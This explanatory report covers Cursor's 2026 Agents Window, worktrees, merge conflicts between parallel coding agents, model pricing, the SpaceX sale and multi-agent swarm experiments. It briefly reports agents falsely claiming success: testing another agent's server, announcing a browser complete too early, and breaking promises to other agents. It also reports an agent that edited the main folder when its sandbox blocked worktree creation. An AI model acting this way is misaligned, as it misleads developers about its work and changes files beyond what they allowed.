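The critics mostly described a different way of working, in which an agent makes a change and the developer then adjusts it by hand. In their view, the new window had removed the tools they used for this.

#### Extensions and themes

The Agents Window did not run VS Code extensions, although compatibility with VS Code had been a reason to choose Cursor. Developers lost Prettier, which formats code automatically, and one warned that their unformatted changes would fail the CI checks. Others missed tools for Docker and Databricks, or the colour theme they had used for eight years.

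Staff suggested running Prettier automatically before each commit, and noted in the *Cursor 3* thread that users could choose light, dark and high-contrast themes and adjust the tint. Cursor's answers about extensions were less consistent. Staff wrote in the launch thread that they were working to improve support, but in *Extensions in Agent Window*, Colin from Cursor said one goal of the new window was to avoid VS Code's constraints, and recommended the editor to anyone who relied on extensions. A user was still asking for parity on 18 October.

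The loss of language servers was more awkward for Cursor, because the launch post had promised "full LSPs" in the new window. Language servers are programs that analyze code so that an editor can find where a function is defined or warn that it doesn't exist. In *Agents Window is NOT GOOD*, staff conceded that the window did not yet have full support for them. The user who started that thread explained that without these checks, it is harder to tell whether a function in agent-written code is real or made up by the model. Cursor listed "go to definition" among the things a developer could do in version 3.1 after jumping from a diff to a file, which addresses part of the complaint.

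#### What the last turn changed

The new review screen compared files with the last commit, so developers had to search for an agent's latest edits among its earlier ones. If an agent wrote 300 lines and then changed five others after a correction, the old screen could show just those five, while the new one showed all 305. One user called the old view "a HUGE feature" and went back to version 2.3 to get it back. Another reported that the diff sometimes showed a whole file as new after an agent edited it.

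A developer can work around the first problem by committing after every turn, so that the next comparison starts from that commit, though this leaves a messier history. Staff said they had fixed some cases of the second problem. They also said that accepting or rejecting single changes was one of the most requested features. For detailed reviews, they advised opening the editor alongside, and they repeated this advice in May.

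#### Losing sight of the code

One developer wrote in the launch thread, "I'm completly blind now." The problem came partly from the missing diffs and extensions and partly from the layout. Each conversation had its own set of open files, so the files vanished when the developer switched to another agent, even if both agents were discussing the same code. Opening a subagent's conversation also covered the main one. The user who reported this used to glance at every subagent's work but stopped because returning to the main conversation took an extra click.

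Version 3.0 removed cloud agents from the editor, even though staff repeatedly described the new window as an addition to it. Developers who had directed those agents from the editor's side panel now had to use the new window or the web, and one said the change had "destroyed" their workflow.

Cursor dealt with several narrower complaints quickly. Versions 3.1 to 3.3 had all come out by 9 May.

| Complaint in April | What happened next |
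|---|---|
| No way to watch several agents side by side | Cursor added tiled panes in version 3.1 |
| No choice of branch for a new cloud agent | Cursor added one in version 3.1 |
| File search full of compiled files | Cursor added filters in version 3.1 |
| No support for a workspace made of several folders | Cursor added it in version 3.2, though some users had trouble setting one up |
| No display of how full the context window is | Staff said to hover over the chat's title; some users saw nothing there |
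| No support for WSL, which runs Linux inside Windows | Staff later tried it briefly and found that it worked |

#### Getting back to the editor

The longest-lasting complaint was about finding the editor, not about agents. After upgrading, some people landed in the Agents Window and thought the editor was gone. One begged Cursor not to replace it, then apologised after finding the menu entry that brings it back. In *The Cursor Agent window and the Editor window*, staff acknowledged that the way to switch was hard to find.

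In April, staff said that Cursor used a small banner to invite people to try the new window. If they dismissed the banner, the window might open by itself once, and after that Cursor would reopen whichever window they had closed last. "We are nudging you to try new features," staff wrote in the *Cursor 3* thread, but they denied wanting to force anybody.

By the end of June, the Agents Window had become harder to avoid. A user running a build from 27 June reported in *Cursor starting in agent mode instead of editor mode* that Cursor opened the Agents Window every time, even after they had closed it in the editor. Staff confirmed in *Opening in Agent Mode* that the change was intended and named a setting to turn it off, but the setting did not always work. In *How do I make Cursor one IDE by default*, staff called this a known bug and told users to close the Agents Window first and then quit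 from the editor. On a Mac this meant pressing Cmd+Q, because the red button left Cursor running and the next launch would ignore the setting.

Cursor later renamed the setting "Window Restoration", so users in the thread *Cursor Always Starts in Agent Mode Instead of IDE Mode* were looking for it under its old name. By mid-November the thread had 83 replies and more than 11,000 views. The editor remained, as staff had promised, but on 14 November another user reported that Cursor always opened the Agents Window when Window Restoration was left at its default.

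## Worktrees and work across several repositories, April to October 2026

The export agent in the last example had its own worktree, so its half-finished code never reached the developer's folder or another agent's test run. Worktrees are a Git feature that other coding tools also use. Anthropic, for example, recommends them for running several Claude Code sessions at once.

Developers also keep agents apart by planning. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 of 14 developers said they divided code and tasks so that their agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One skipped this step and resolved the merge conflicts later. Developers who use worktrees still need to plan, because worktrees keep changes apart only until somebody merges them.

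### What a worktree shares with the main folder

A worktree has its own files and its own checked-out branch. It shares nearly everything else with the main folder, including the commit history and the list of branches. The main exceptions in Git's manual are `HEAD`, which records what the folder has checked out, and the index, which holds staged changes. Because the commit history is shared, the developer can see an agent's commits from the main folder immediately, without uploading or downloading anything. Uncommitted edits stay in the worktree.

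By default, Git does not let two worktrees check out the same branch. If it did, a commit in one worktree would move the branch forward while the files in the other stayed as they were. Each agent therefore normally gets its own branch.

A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. In most projects, Git ignores installed packages and the `.env` file, which holds local settings such as passwords and the database address. Without them, an agent can edit the shop but can't run it, much like the cloud agents of 2025.

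### One task, from creation to cleanup

Suppose an agent is to add gift wrapping to the web shop. The steps below follow Cursor's *Worktrees* documentation.

1. The developer selects a worktree when starting the agent in the Agents Window, and Cursor creates the new folder.
2. Cursor looks for a setup file, `.cursor/worktrees.json`, and runs the commands in it. For the shop, these would create a Python environment, install the packages and copy `.env` from the main folder.
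3. The agent edits `checkout.py` and runs the tests in the new folder. The developer's own copy of the file doesn't change.
4. The developer reviews the diff and tries the shop. If it runs properly only in the main folder, the developer can move the agent's branch there with one click.
5. The developer commits the work and opens a pull request, either from the worktree or after bringing the changes into the main folder.
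6. Cursor eventually deletes the worktree. By default it checks every six hours and keeps the newest 25 on the machine, counting all projects together.

Since version 3.5, the cleanup can also delete worktrees that the developer made by hand with Git. Commits survive because they are in the shared repository, but uncommitted edits exist only in the deleted folder, so developers lose any experiment they haven't committed.

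### One database, one port 3000

The copied `.env` contains the same database address as the original, so every agent's version of the shop reads and writes the same data. One of Cursor's sample setup files also runs migrations, which change the database's structure. If an agent renames a column and runs its migration, the shop may stop working in every other folder. A team can avoid this by having the setup script create a new database and write its address into the copied file.

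Network ports cause similar trouble. In *How to work with worktrees?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Ingvar wrote that agents in different worktrees always tried to use the same development server on port 3000. The second server may fail to start. Worse, the second agent may then open port 3000 in a browser, test the first agent's version of the shop, and report success without having run its own code.

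Each worktree also needs its own installed packages. If they take up 1 GB, 25 worktrees need 25 GB. Linking every worktree to one shared copy would save space, but Cursor advises against it because it can cause problems in the main folder. If one agent upgraded a package, the change would presumably affect every folder that uses the shared copy. Cursor recommends a faster package manager instead, which saves time but not necessarily disk space.

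Cloud agents don't compete for ports, but they can still interfere with one another's data if they share a test database.

### The menu that version 3.0 took away

Before Cursor 3, developers chose between Local, Worktree and Cloud in a menu in the editor. An Apply button copied the finished changes to the main folder, and they could undo this if the result was wrong. On 2 April, version 3.0 deprecated the menu's worktree option and added the `/worktree` command, according to Cursor's release notes. (It also added `/best-of-n`, which gives several models the same task in separate worktrees.)

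In a second *Cursor 3* forum thread about this change, Cursor said the command gave developers more control over when work moved to a worktree. After that, worktree management was "fully agentic". The command gave the agent written instructions, and the agent created the worktree by running terminal commands.

This was often unreliable. One user with a build from 4 April couldn't find the command in the Agents Window. Others found it, but their agents ignored the setup file or edited the main folder. A user who had relied on worktrees tried more than 20 times without getting one session to work in a worktree, then went back to Cursor 2. That user's sandbox, which restricts an agent's commands, stopped the agent from creating the folder. The agent then either asked for permission to run a series of commands outside the sandbox or carried on in the main folder, where it made "a mess of changes".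 Applying finished work used to take one click, but now it took another round of model calls, which used tokens.

One user suggested a better division of labour, in which the model would request a worktree and ordinary code would create it.

The old version had problems, though some users remembered it as flawless. In January and February, users reported in thread titles on Cursor's forum that agents were writing to the main folder and that Cursor was failing to detect the setup file on remote machines.

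The Agents Window already had a Worktree option in early April, but one user reported that it had no effect, and another that the window kept showing the main folder's branch and changes. Version 3.2 added what Cursor's *Worktrees in Agents Window* calls native support. Futurum Group's *Cursor 3.2 Reframes the IDE as an Agent Execution Runtime* (2026) dates that release to 24 April, so the gap in native support lasted 22 days. Cursor did not restore the editor's worktree menu. In the thread *Does cursor IDE agent allow to open worktree from workspace*, which includes a report on a build from 27 June, staff said that the slash commands worked only in the editor and confirmed that a button for moving from the Agents Window to the editor could open the wrong folder.

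An experiment from March 2026 supports the users who wanted software to enforce the separation. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) had a manager agent divide large tasks among worker agents. In one version, the workers shared a folder and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. In the other, each worker had its own worktree. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the scores are out of 100.

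| Task | One agent | Several, shared folder | Several, worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python libraries | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Reproducing research papers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |

On the research papers, the agents sharing a folder did worse than one agent working alone. Newer models may be better at following the manager's instructions, but a separate folder protects the files even when an agent fails to follow them.

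Worktrees did not make the work faster, however. On the Python libraries, four workers and their manager took 1,583 seconds on average, against 693 for the single agent. The workers ran in parallel, but the manager merged and tested their branches one at a time. Eight workers scored lower than four.

### Two agents change the same function

Suppose `shipping.py` contains this function:

```
def delivery_charge(total):
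    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

One agent adds express delivery for $12. Another, in a different worktree, adds delivery abroad for $20. They start from the same commit and produce these two versions:

```
# First agent
def delivery_charge(total, express=False):
    if total >= 50 and not express:
        return 0
    return 12 if express else 5

# Second agent
def delivery_charge(total, abroad=False):
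    if total >= 50 and not abroad:
        return 0
    return 20 if abroad else 5
```

Each version passes its own tests. The first branch merges easily, but Git reports a conflict on the second because both agents changed the same three lines. The function needs both options, but neither the branches nor the prompts give a price for an express parcel going abroad. An agent told to resolve the conflict might add both surcharges, $7 and $15, to the basic $5, for a total of $27. The code would look sensible and the existing tests would pass, but the shop's owner might want a different price.

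In a shared folder, the second agent might have overwritten the first one's work, or it might have noticed the new option and asked about the price. Worktrees prevent the overwriting, but the question about the price comes up only after both agents have finished. *Claim Plane* (2026) argues more generally that isolating files doesn't show whether two planned changes are compatible. It proposes that agents declare what they intend to change, so that a control program can catch incompatible plans before it accepts the edits.

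#### How often this happens

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tested pairs of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for conflicts. They used one pair per repository, and both pull requests in each pair had been open at the same time. When the same product, such as Cursor or Codex, had written both, 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) conflicted. Pairs from different products conflicted 41.7% of the time, but this doesn't show that mixing products causes conflicts. When the researchers later compared pairs within 60 repositories, the gap was smaller and could be due to chance (*p* = 0.078).

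The follow-up study, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two pull requests had not edited any of the same files. This happened because many of the branches had started from different commits. If one agent starts from today's `main` and another started from last month's, Git compares both branches with their last common commit, which is a month old. The newer branch's changes then include everything colleagues have merged since that commit, so the older branch may conflict with a colleague's work rather than the other agent's. The researchers could rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly.

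Agents that start together from an up-to-date `main` should therefore conflict less often than the 19.8% suggests. But agents working on parts of one feature are more likely to change the same files than two arbitrary pull requests are.

Smaller tasks also help avoid merge conflicts. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, measured how often agents' pull requests conflicted with their target branch. The rate was about 10% for pull requests of around two changed lines and almost 30% for those of around 25. Cursor's pull requests had a 20% conflict rate overall. The sample contains only unmerged pull requests, so the true rates are probably lower.

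A trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds in tests by Subramanian and colleagues, so developers have little reason to guess which branches will conflict. Checking all 45 pairs among ten branches would take about a second.

Agents that can message each other still have trouble building overlapping features. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents such features to build in separate environments and let them exchange messages. Agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't improve the success rate. Agents broke promises to each other and made false assumptions about what the other was doing. Those models are now old, but it would still be simpler to give express and foreign delivery to the same agent.

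### A clean merge that breaks the shop

Git compares text, so it can miss two changes that contradict each other in different places. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example that could easily happen in the web shop. One agent speeds up the site with a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing price-update function to clear the old copy. Meanwhile, another agent, unaware of the cache, adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing straight to the database, which leaves the old copies in the cache.

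Git merges the two branches without a conflict. A customer then looks at a $100 coat, and the shop caches the price. When the owner starts a sale, the new function sets the price in the database to $80, but the next customer still sees the cached price of $100.

Neither agent made a mistake in the code it had been given. CI may still pass on the merged code if the first agent's tests use only the old update function and the second agent's tests check only the database. To catch the bug, a test would have to read a price, change it with the new function and read it again. That test would pass on the second agent's branch, which has no cache, and fail only after the merge.

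*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) describes another case, based on a merge in jsoup, a Java library. The code tidied the spaces in a text twice. Two developers each removed one of the calls as unnecessary, but they removed different ones, so the merged code no longer tidied the spaces at all. Two agents told to clean up the same code could do the same. The researchers built a tool that automatically writes tests to find such conflicts, and its best configuration detected 9 of 28 conflicts.

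Nobody knows how common these failures are among parallel agents. Xia and colleagues had agents repeat the work from 417 pairs of merged pull requests in Django, a Python web framework. Only one of 834 runs produced a failure that appeared when the two changes were combined but in neither change alone. That rate is probably too low for everyday work, because developers and reviewers had already made those pull requests compatible. In tasks that the researchers designed to fail, by changing a function that the other agent's code had to use, 105 of 108 runs failed.

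In the designed tasks, a short message describing the other change prevented the failure in 89 of 108 runs. The message was accurate and complete because the other change was already finished, which is rarely the case while two agents are working. A developer can get much of the same benefit by merging one branch first, then telling the other agent what changed and having it update from `main` and rerun all the tests.

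### One project in several repositories

Many companies split one product across several repositories. Suppose the shop's phone app is in one and its server in another. From version 3.0, the Agents Window listed agents from both in the same sidebar. This is enough for unrelated tasks, but if the server agent renames something the app uses, the developer has to tell the app agent.

Version 3.2 added multi-root workspaces, which let one session cover several folders. An agent can then change the server and search the app for code that depends on the change. Cursor's *Multi-root support in Agents Window* shows that users couldn't include WSL folders at first, and that several immediately asked for the same feature in the cloud. At the time, a cloud agent could use only one repository. *Cloud Agents + Multiple Repositories (non-monorepo setup)* describes the problem for prasad_subrahmanya, who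 had separate repositories for the frontend, backend, mobile app and documentation, and could give an agent access to only one.

On 13 May, Cursor extended cloud agents and automations to environments with several repositories. Cursor copies all the chosen repositories onto the agent's machine, where the agent can run tests that involve more than one of them. In a testimonial in Cursor's own announcement, *Development environments for your cloud agents* by Whitmore, Wetterau and Bradford, a manager at the analytics company Amplitude says this is what makes the company's automations useful, because an agent can start from a problem reported in Slack and work out which repositories need changing. Cursor staff confirmed in *Can't setup a multi-repo Cloud Agent environment* that setup failed immediately for code hosted on GitLab. In mid-August, long-running agents still couldn't use these environments,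 according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

Cursor's *Cloud Agent Canvases and Environment Improvements* raised the machine's limit to 300 repositories on 16 October, and the company said that large environments loaded five times faster. The agent still has to find the relevant code in those repositories, and can read only as much as fits in its context window.

According to Cursor's documentation, the agent returns its finished work as a separate pull request for each repository it changed. Suppose a server sends an app a field called `delivery`, and an agent renames it to `delivery_charge` in the code for both. If the server and app shared a repository, one merge would update both, but when they're in separate repositories, somebody has to merge one pull request first, and the two `main` branches won't work together until the other is merged. The agent's tests won't reveal this,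 because its machine already has both changes.

Customers may keep an old version of the app on their phones for months, so merging the two pull requests within seconds of each other wouldn't solve the problem for them. It is safer to use three pull requests. The first makes the server send the charge under both names, the second switches the app to the new name, and the third removes the old name from the server. The developer has to wait to merge the third until hardly anyone still uses the old app.

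## Choosing a model for each task, and what it costs

In the Agents Window, a developer can give each agent a different model. In the order-export example, a cheap model could probably write the script that fills the test database. The export itself handles customers' data and has a tricky date boundary, so a stronger model might be worth the extra money. Some models also have settings such as Fast mode, which costs more, and effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

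In late November 2026, Cursor's *Models & Pricing* listed dozens of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and others, though the model picker hid most of the older ones by default. Cursor counts four as its own: Grok 4.7, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.5 and Composer 2.5. New subscriptions include a usage allowance for these four only, so using any other model costs extra from the first request.

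Cursor doesn't always use only the model selected in the picker. If a request to Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest model on the list, triggers a security guardrail, Claude Opus answers it instead. According to Cursor's *Usage and limits*, a subagent can also run another company's model while the picker still shows Composer, and Cursor bills that part at the other model's price.

### Letting Cursor choose

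Developers who don't want to choose a model can select Auto. On team plans, Cursor Router has chosen the model since 22 July. It classifies each request by type and complexity, then sends it to a model that should give a comparable result for less money. Auto has three modes. Cost uses the older selection method, Balance weighs intelligence, speed and price, and Intelligence favours stronger models. Individual subscribers get only Cost mode.

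O'Keefe and Volkov report in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* that Intelligence satisfied users more than Fable did, at 68% lower cost. These are Cursor's own figures, and Fable is an expensive baseline. Developers who already reserve Fable for hard problems would save less by switching to Auto. Satisfaction also differs from correctness, since a user may be happy with a change whose bug turns up a week later.

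Cursor hides the routed model by default, so users may not know which model they got. In the forum thread *Cost difference when using Auto+Composer*, one user asked how they could trust Auto to pick the right model. Companies can block particular models, but they can't use the router unless they allow Grok 4.5, its cheap option.

### Composer, Grok and the SpaceX deal

Composer is the family of coding models that Cursor has trained since 2025. Composer 2, from March 2026, reportedly started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and continue training it, which is much cheaper than training a new model from scratch. Cursor trained its copy further on code and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

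Cursor compares models with its own test, CursorBench, whose tasks come from its engineers' real coding sessions. These tasks are closer to everyday use than programming puzzles are. But Cursor chooses the tasks and also sells Composer, one of the models tested, so a high score for Composer may not predict how well it works on a codebase unlike Cursor's.

InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* reported in April that cloud agents ran on Composer 2. Cursor's launch post only recommended that model for quick iteration. Cursor's current pricing documentation doesn't tie cloud agents to any one model and no longer lists Composer 2.

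SpaceX's purchase of Cursor grew out of an agreement about computing power. In April 2026, SpaceX and its AI company, xAI, agreed to let Cursor train Composer on their Colossus supercomputer. Amplifying also lists a reported option for SpaceX to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year, or to pay $10 billion to keep collaborating. The companies agreed on a sale in June. On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that the sale was complete and promised customers "more capable models at lower cost".

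By then Cursor was already helping to train Grok, xAI's family of models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, dates their first joint model, Grok 4.5, to July. Grok 4.6 came out two days before the sale closed, and Grok 4.7 followed. All three have a standard price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Composer 2.5 costs less than half as much. So far, the promised saving has come mainly as larger allowances for subscribers.

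### OpenAI's withdrawal

On 28 August, two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract under which Cursor offers OpenAI's models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said it would not supply any new models before then.

OpenAI's stated reason was that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision makes access to models a competitive tool and strengthens Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

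It is unclear whether the shutoff happened on time. Cursor's price list on 23 November still included three GPT-5.6 models but no later OpenAI model, and on 27 November Cursor still named OpenAI among its suppliers. OpenAI had told users that it would announce the official date once both companies confirmed it, and that Cursor might end access sooner.

OpenAI suggests three ways to keep using its models in Cursor, and each has limits for somebody running several agents:

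- Developers can enter their own OpenAI API key, which lets them pay OpenAI directly. OpenAI describes this as working with Cursor's local features, so it may not help with cloud agents. It also gets in the way of Cursor's own models. Staff confirmed in *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled* that Cursor blocks requests to Composer and Grok while such a key is switched on.
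- They can install the Codex extension. The Agents Window launched without support for VS Code extensions, so this probably means working in the editor.
- They can connect Cursor to a service such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure that also sells access to OpenAI's models. This requires a separate account.

Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 5.5, remain available, but new customers pay for them separately. When the agent uses Fable, Anthropic stores the agent's inputs and outputs to check for harmful use. Teams, and individuals with privacy mode on, must approve this storage before they can use the model.

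### Giving one task to several models

A developer can try several models and compare the results instead of choosing one in advance. Cursor 3 added the `/best-of-n` command for this. Suppose the shop's orders page takes eight seconds to load.

1. In the editor, the developer types `/best-of-n composer, sonnet, gemini make the orders page load faster`.
2. A parent agent creates a worktree for each model.
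3. The models work on the task separately. Composer adds a database index, Sonnet loads 50 orders at a time instead of all of them, and Gemini stores a finished copy of the page.
4. The parent agent compares the three results and comments on them.
5. The developer picks one, or asks the parent to combine parts of several into a single commit. In this case, the index and the shorter list would work well together.

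The combined version is new code that none of the three models has tested, so the developer should run the tests again. Gemini's stored copy may leave out orders that arrived in the last few minutes, a problem that timing the code wouldn't reveal.

At launch, the command didn't work with Cursor's Plan Mode. One user in the *Cursor 3* worktree thread had chosen Cursor because it could produce several user interface proposals at once. That is a good use of the feature, because a person can compare three page designs in seconds.

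#### How much three attempts help

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.6, one model would succeed on 60% of tasks, and at least one of three would succeed on about 94% (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936). If the models differ in ability, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is replaced by the product of their individual chances of failure. With success rates of 70%, 60% and 50%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.94.

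Models tend to fail on the same tasks. They have learned from much of the same public code, and in `/best-of-n` they all receive the same prompt. If the prompt doesn't specify whether a discount affects free delivery, all three may make the same wrong guess.

Suppose half of the tasks are clear and each model succeeds on 90% of them, while the other half are vague and each model succeeds on only 30%. Each model's average is still 60%. At least one of three models succeeds on 99.9% of the clear tasks (1 − 0.1³) and 65.7% of the vague ones (1 − 0.7³), or about 83% overall. The overlap in their failures lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by about 11 percentage points.

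Someone must then pick the right version. In the same example, all three succeed on about 38% of tasks and all fail on 17%, so the choice matters only on the remaining 45%, where some succeed and some fail. Picking at random brings the overall success rate back to 60%, the same as one model alone. If the developer and the parent agent pick a good version in 70% of these mixed cases, the overall rate is 0.38 + 0.7 × 0.45, or about 69%. Three runs then gain nine percentage points over one, not the 34 predicted by the simple formula.

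With a dependable test, the developer can choose between the models' results, but also has less need to run the models in parallel. The developer can run one model, test its result, and try another model only if the test fails. In the example above, trying up to three models this way takes about 1.65 runs on average and finds a working version as often as running all three in parallel. Parallel runs reduce waiting time but use nearly twice as many tokens.

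### What one run costs

Cursor charges by the token, with separate rates for new input, cached input and output. Most tokens in a long agent run are cached input because every call resends the conversation so far.

Suppose a task takes 40 calls to the model, with prompts averaging a little over 50,000 tokens. In total, it uses roughly 100,000 tokens of new input, two million of cached input and 20,000 of output. The table applies the rates from 23 November, in dollars per million tokens. For Claude, the new-input column uses the rate for writing to the cache, which is slightly higher than the ordinary input rate.

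| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of this run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.50 | 0.10 | 10.00 | $0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | $1.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 6.00 | $1.32 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | 3.00 | 0.50 | 15.00 | $1.60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.50 | 0.25 | 50.00 | $2.75 |

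Grok 4.7 has much lower input and output rates than Claude Opus 5.5, but the two cost about the same on this task because Grok's cached input costs two and a half times as much. Fast mode more than triples the cost of Composer. The comparison is rough because models split text into tokens differently and some need more steps to finish a job.

Running the orders-page task on Sonnet alone would cost $0.65, and running it on Composer, Sonnet and Gemini would cost $1.75, plus the cost of having the parent agent set up the runs and compare the results. The extra $1.10 is small compared with the cost of the developer's time. If reading two more diffs takes ten minutes and the developer earns $60 an hour, the reading costs $10.

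Teams and Enterprise customers pay an additional $0.25 per million tokens on most models from other companies. The charge applies to cached tokens too, so it adds $0.53 to a run of this size. That raises the price of the Opus run by 41% and the Sonnet run by 82%. Models whose cached input costs less than $0.10 per million tokens are exempt, but the charge applies to Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon because their cached input costs exactly $0.10.

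### The plans since October

On 12 October, SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), formerly xAI, began selling Cursor as part of The X Subscription, along with Grok and the paid version of the social network X. *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026) describes this as SpaceX's attempt to bill developers for all three together. Each paid plan includes a weekly allowance for Cursor's own models.

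| Plan | Price per month | Allowance | Allowance per dollar (Plus = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | – |
| Plus | $8 | Base amount | 1 |
| Premium | $30 | 4 times Plus | 1.07 |
| Super | $100 | 15 times Plus | 1.2 |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 times Plus | 2 |

Running agents in the cloud requires at least the Premium plan. The Plus plan also excludes Auto, automations and other companies' models. Cursor's *Pricing* recommends Super for people who use agents every day and Ultra for the heaviest users. It lists each plan's allowance only as a multiple of Plus, so developers can't work out in advance how many tasks a plan will cover. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) states that each plan includes at least twice as much coding with the company's own models as the comparable old Cursor plan.

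Chatting with Grok or making pictures with it uses the same allowance as coding. Unused allowance expires at the end of each week. A developer who runs out can wait for the next week, upgrade, or buy prepaid credit that lasts a year. Claude, GPT and Gemini always use this credit. Developers can set a monthly limit on the extra spending, which is a sensible precaution before leaving several agents to work unattended.

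The new plans are a better deal for developers who are happy with Grok or Composer than for those who prefer Claude. According to Amplifying, the old $20 Pro plan included $20 of model usage at API prices. A new customer who wants $20 of Claude usage each month has to pay $30 for Premium and another $20 for that usage.

Existing subscribers may keep their old plans, which have separate monthly allowances for Cursor's models and other companies' models. On 24 August, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Cursor had removed the words "at least $20" from the description of the second allowance, which makes its size less clear.

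### Complaints about bills and lock-in

Unexpected bills were a problem well before Cursor 3. In June 2025, Cursor dropped a system that cut users off after 500 requests. Willison wrote in *Cursor clarifying our pricing* that many people used to the old limit had run up substantial charges. Cursor offered refunds for unexpected usage between 16 June and 4 July.

After Cursor 3's release, InfoQ collected further complaints from Reddit and Hacker News. One person said they had been spending $2,000 a week on premium models in Cursor, then switched to Claude Code and got as much done for a tenth of the price. This is an extreme anecdote. At the listed rates for Claude 4.6 Opus, $2,000 would pay for about 940 runs of the size worked out above, so this person must have been running very long tasks, many agents, or both. They had also moved from per-token pricing to a fixed-price subscription, which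 could explain much of the saving.

Another user estimated that the same work took 12% of a day's allowance in Claude Code and 80% in Cursor. InfoQ suggests that the harness may explain the difference, since it controls how much text is sent with each call. That is possible, but the percentages are of different allowances, so they don't show that Cursor used more tokens.

Other users worried about depending on one company. One Reddit commenter wanted a command centre for all their AI agents without being locked into a single vendor. Lee Robinson of Cursor replied that Cursor supports models from all vendors. That was a fair description of the model picker in April, but it didn't fully answer the complaint, because running Claude inside Cursor's harness is different from managing Claude Code and Codex agents in the same window.

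Robinson's reply also became less reassuring once OpenAI decided to leave and new plans stopped including other companies' models. Willison had argued in 2025 that $200 subscriptions were a form of lock-in, because most engineers could justify one but not two. A developer on today's Ultra plan who prefers Claude pays Cursor $200 a month plus a charge for every Claude request, and so has a strong incentive to make do with Grok or switch to Claude Code.

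## Cursor's experiments with hundreds of agents, January to July 2026

A developer who runs five agents in the Agents Window decides what each one does. Cursor's researchers have also given one goal to hundreds of agents, a group Cursor calls a swarm, and let the agents divide up the work. The swarms ran on a separate research harness, and an ordinary session in the Agents Window doesn't start one. In February 2026, Cursor let some users try part of this research.

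### Building a web browser

The first big test began as a side project in November 2025, when Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, wanted to see how far the newest models could get in building a web browser. He chose a browser because it is enormous, public standards define what it should do, and anyone can see whether a page looks right (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

Lin asked Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine, the part of a browser that turns a page's code into a picture, and then repeatedly told it to "keep going". Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model soon lost track and announced success long before it had a browser. Lin then split the plan into tasks and started an agent for each by hand. This was faster but not much better, because the agents couldn't communicate with each other. After switching to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which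 followed instructions more exactly, Lin began writing a harness to coordinate many agents.

#### Coordination schemes that failed

At first, all the agents had the same role. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, an agent had to lock the file before writing to it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as one to three would have. Lin then dropped the lock and had the harness reject any write if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but no agent was responsible for the browser as a whole, so they picked small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts.

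Next, Lin gave the agents different jobs. A planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. This made an agent responsible for the hard parts, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and nobody could correct a bad plan until the next round.

Lin therefore merged the planner into the executor and removed the judge. The remaining lead agent had to plan, explore the code, hand out tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It stopped for no apparent reason, did the workers' tasks itself, or claimed the browser was complete.

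The design that worked arranged the agents in a tree. A root planner was responsible for the whole goal and wrote no code. It could give part of the goal to a subplanner, which could divide that part again. Each worker did one task in its own copy of the repository, then sent a single report, including any doubts or surprises, to the planner that had assigned the task. Workers didn't communicate with each other. Lin also removed an agent that had checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

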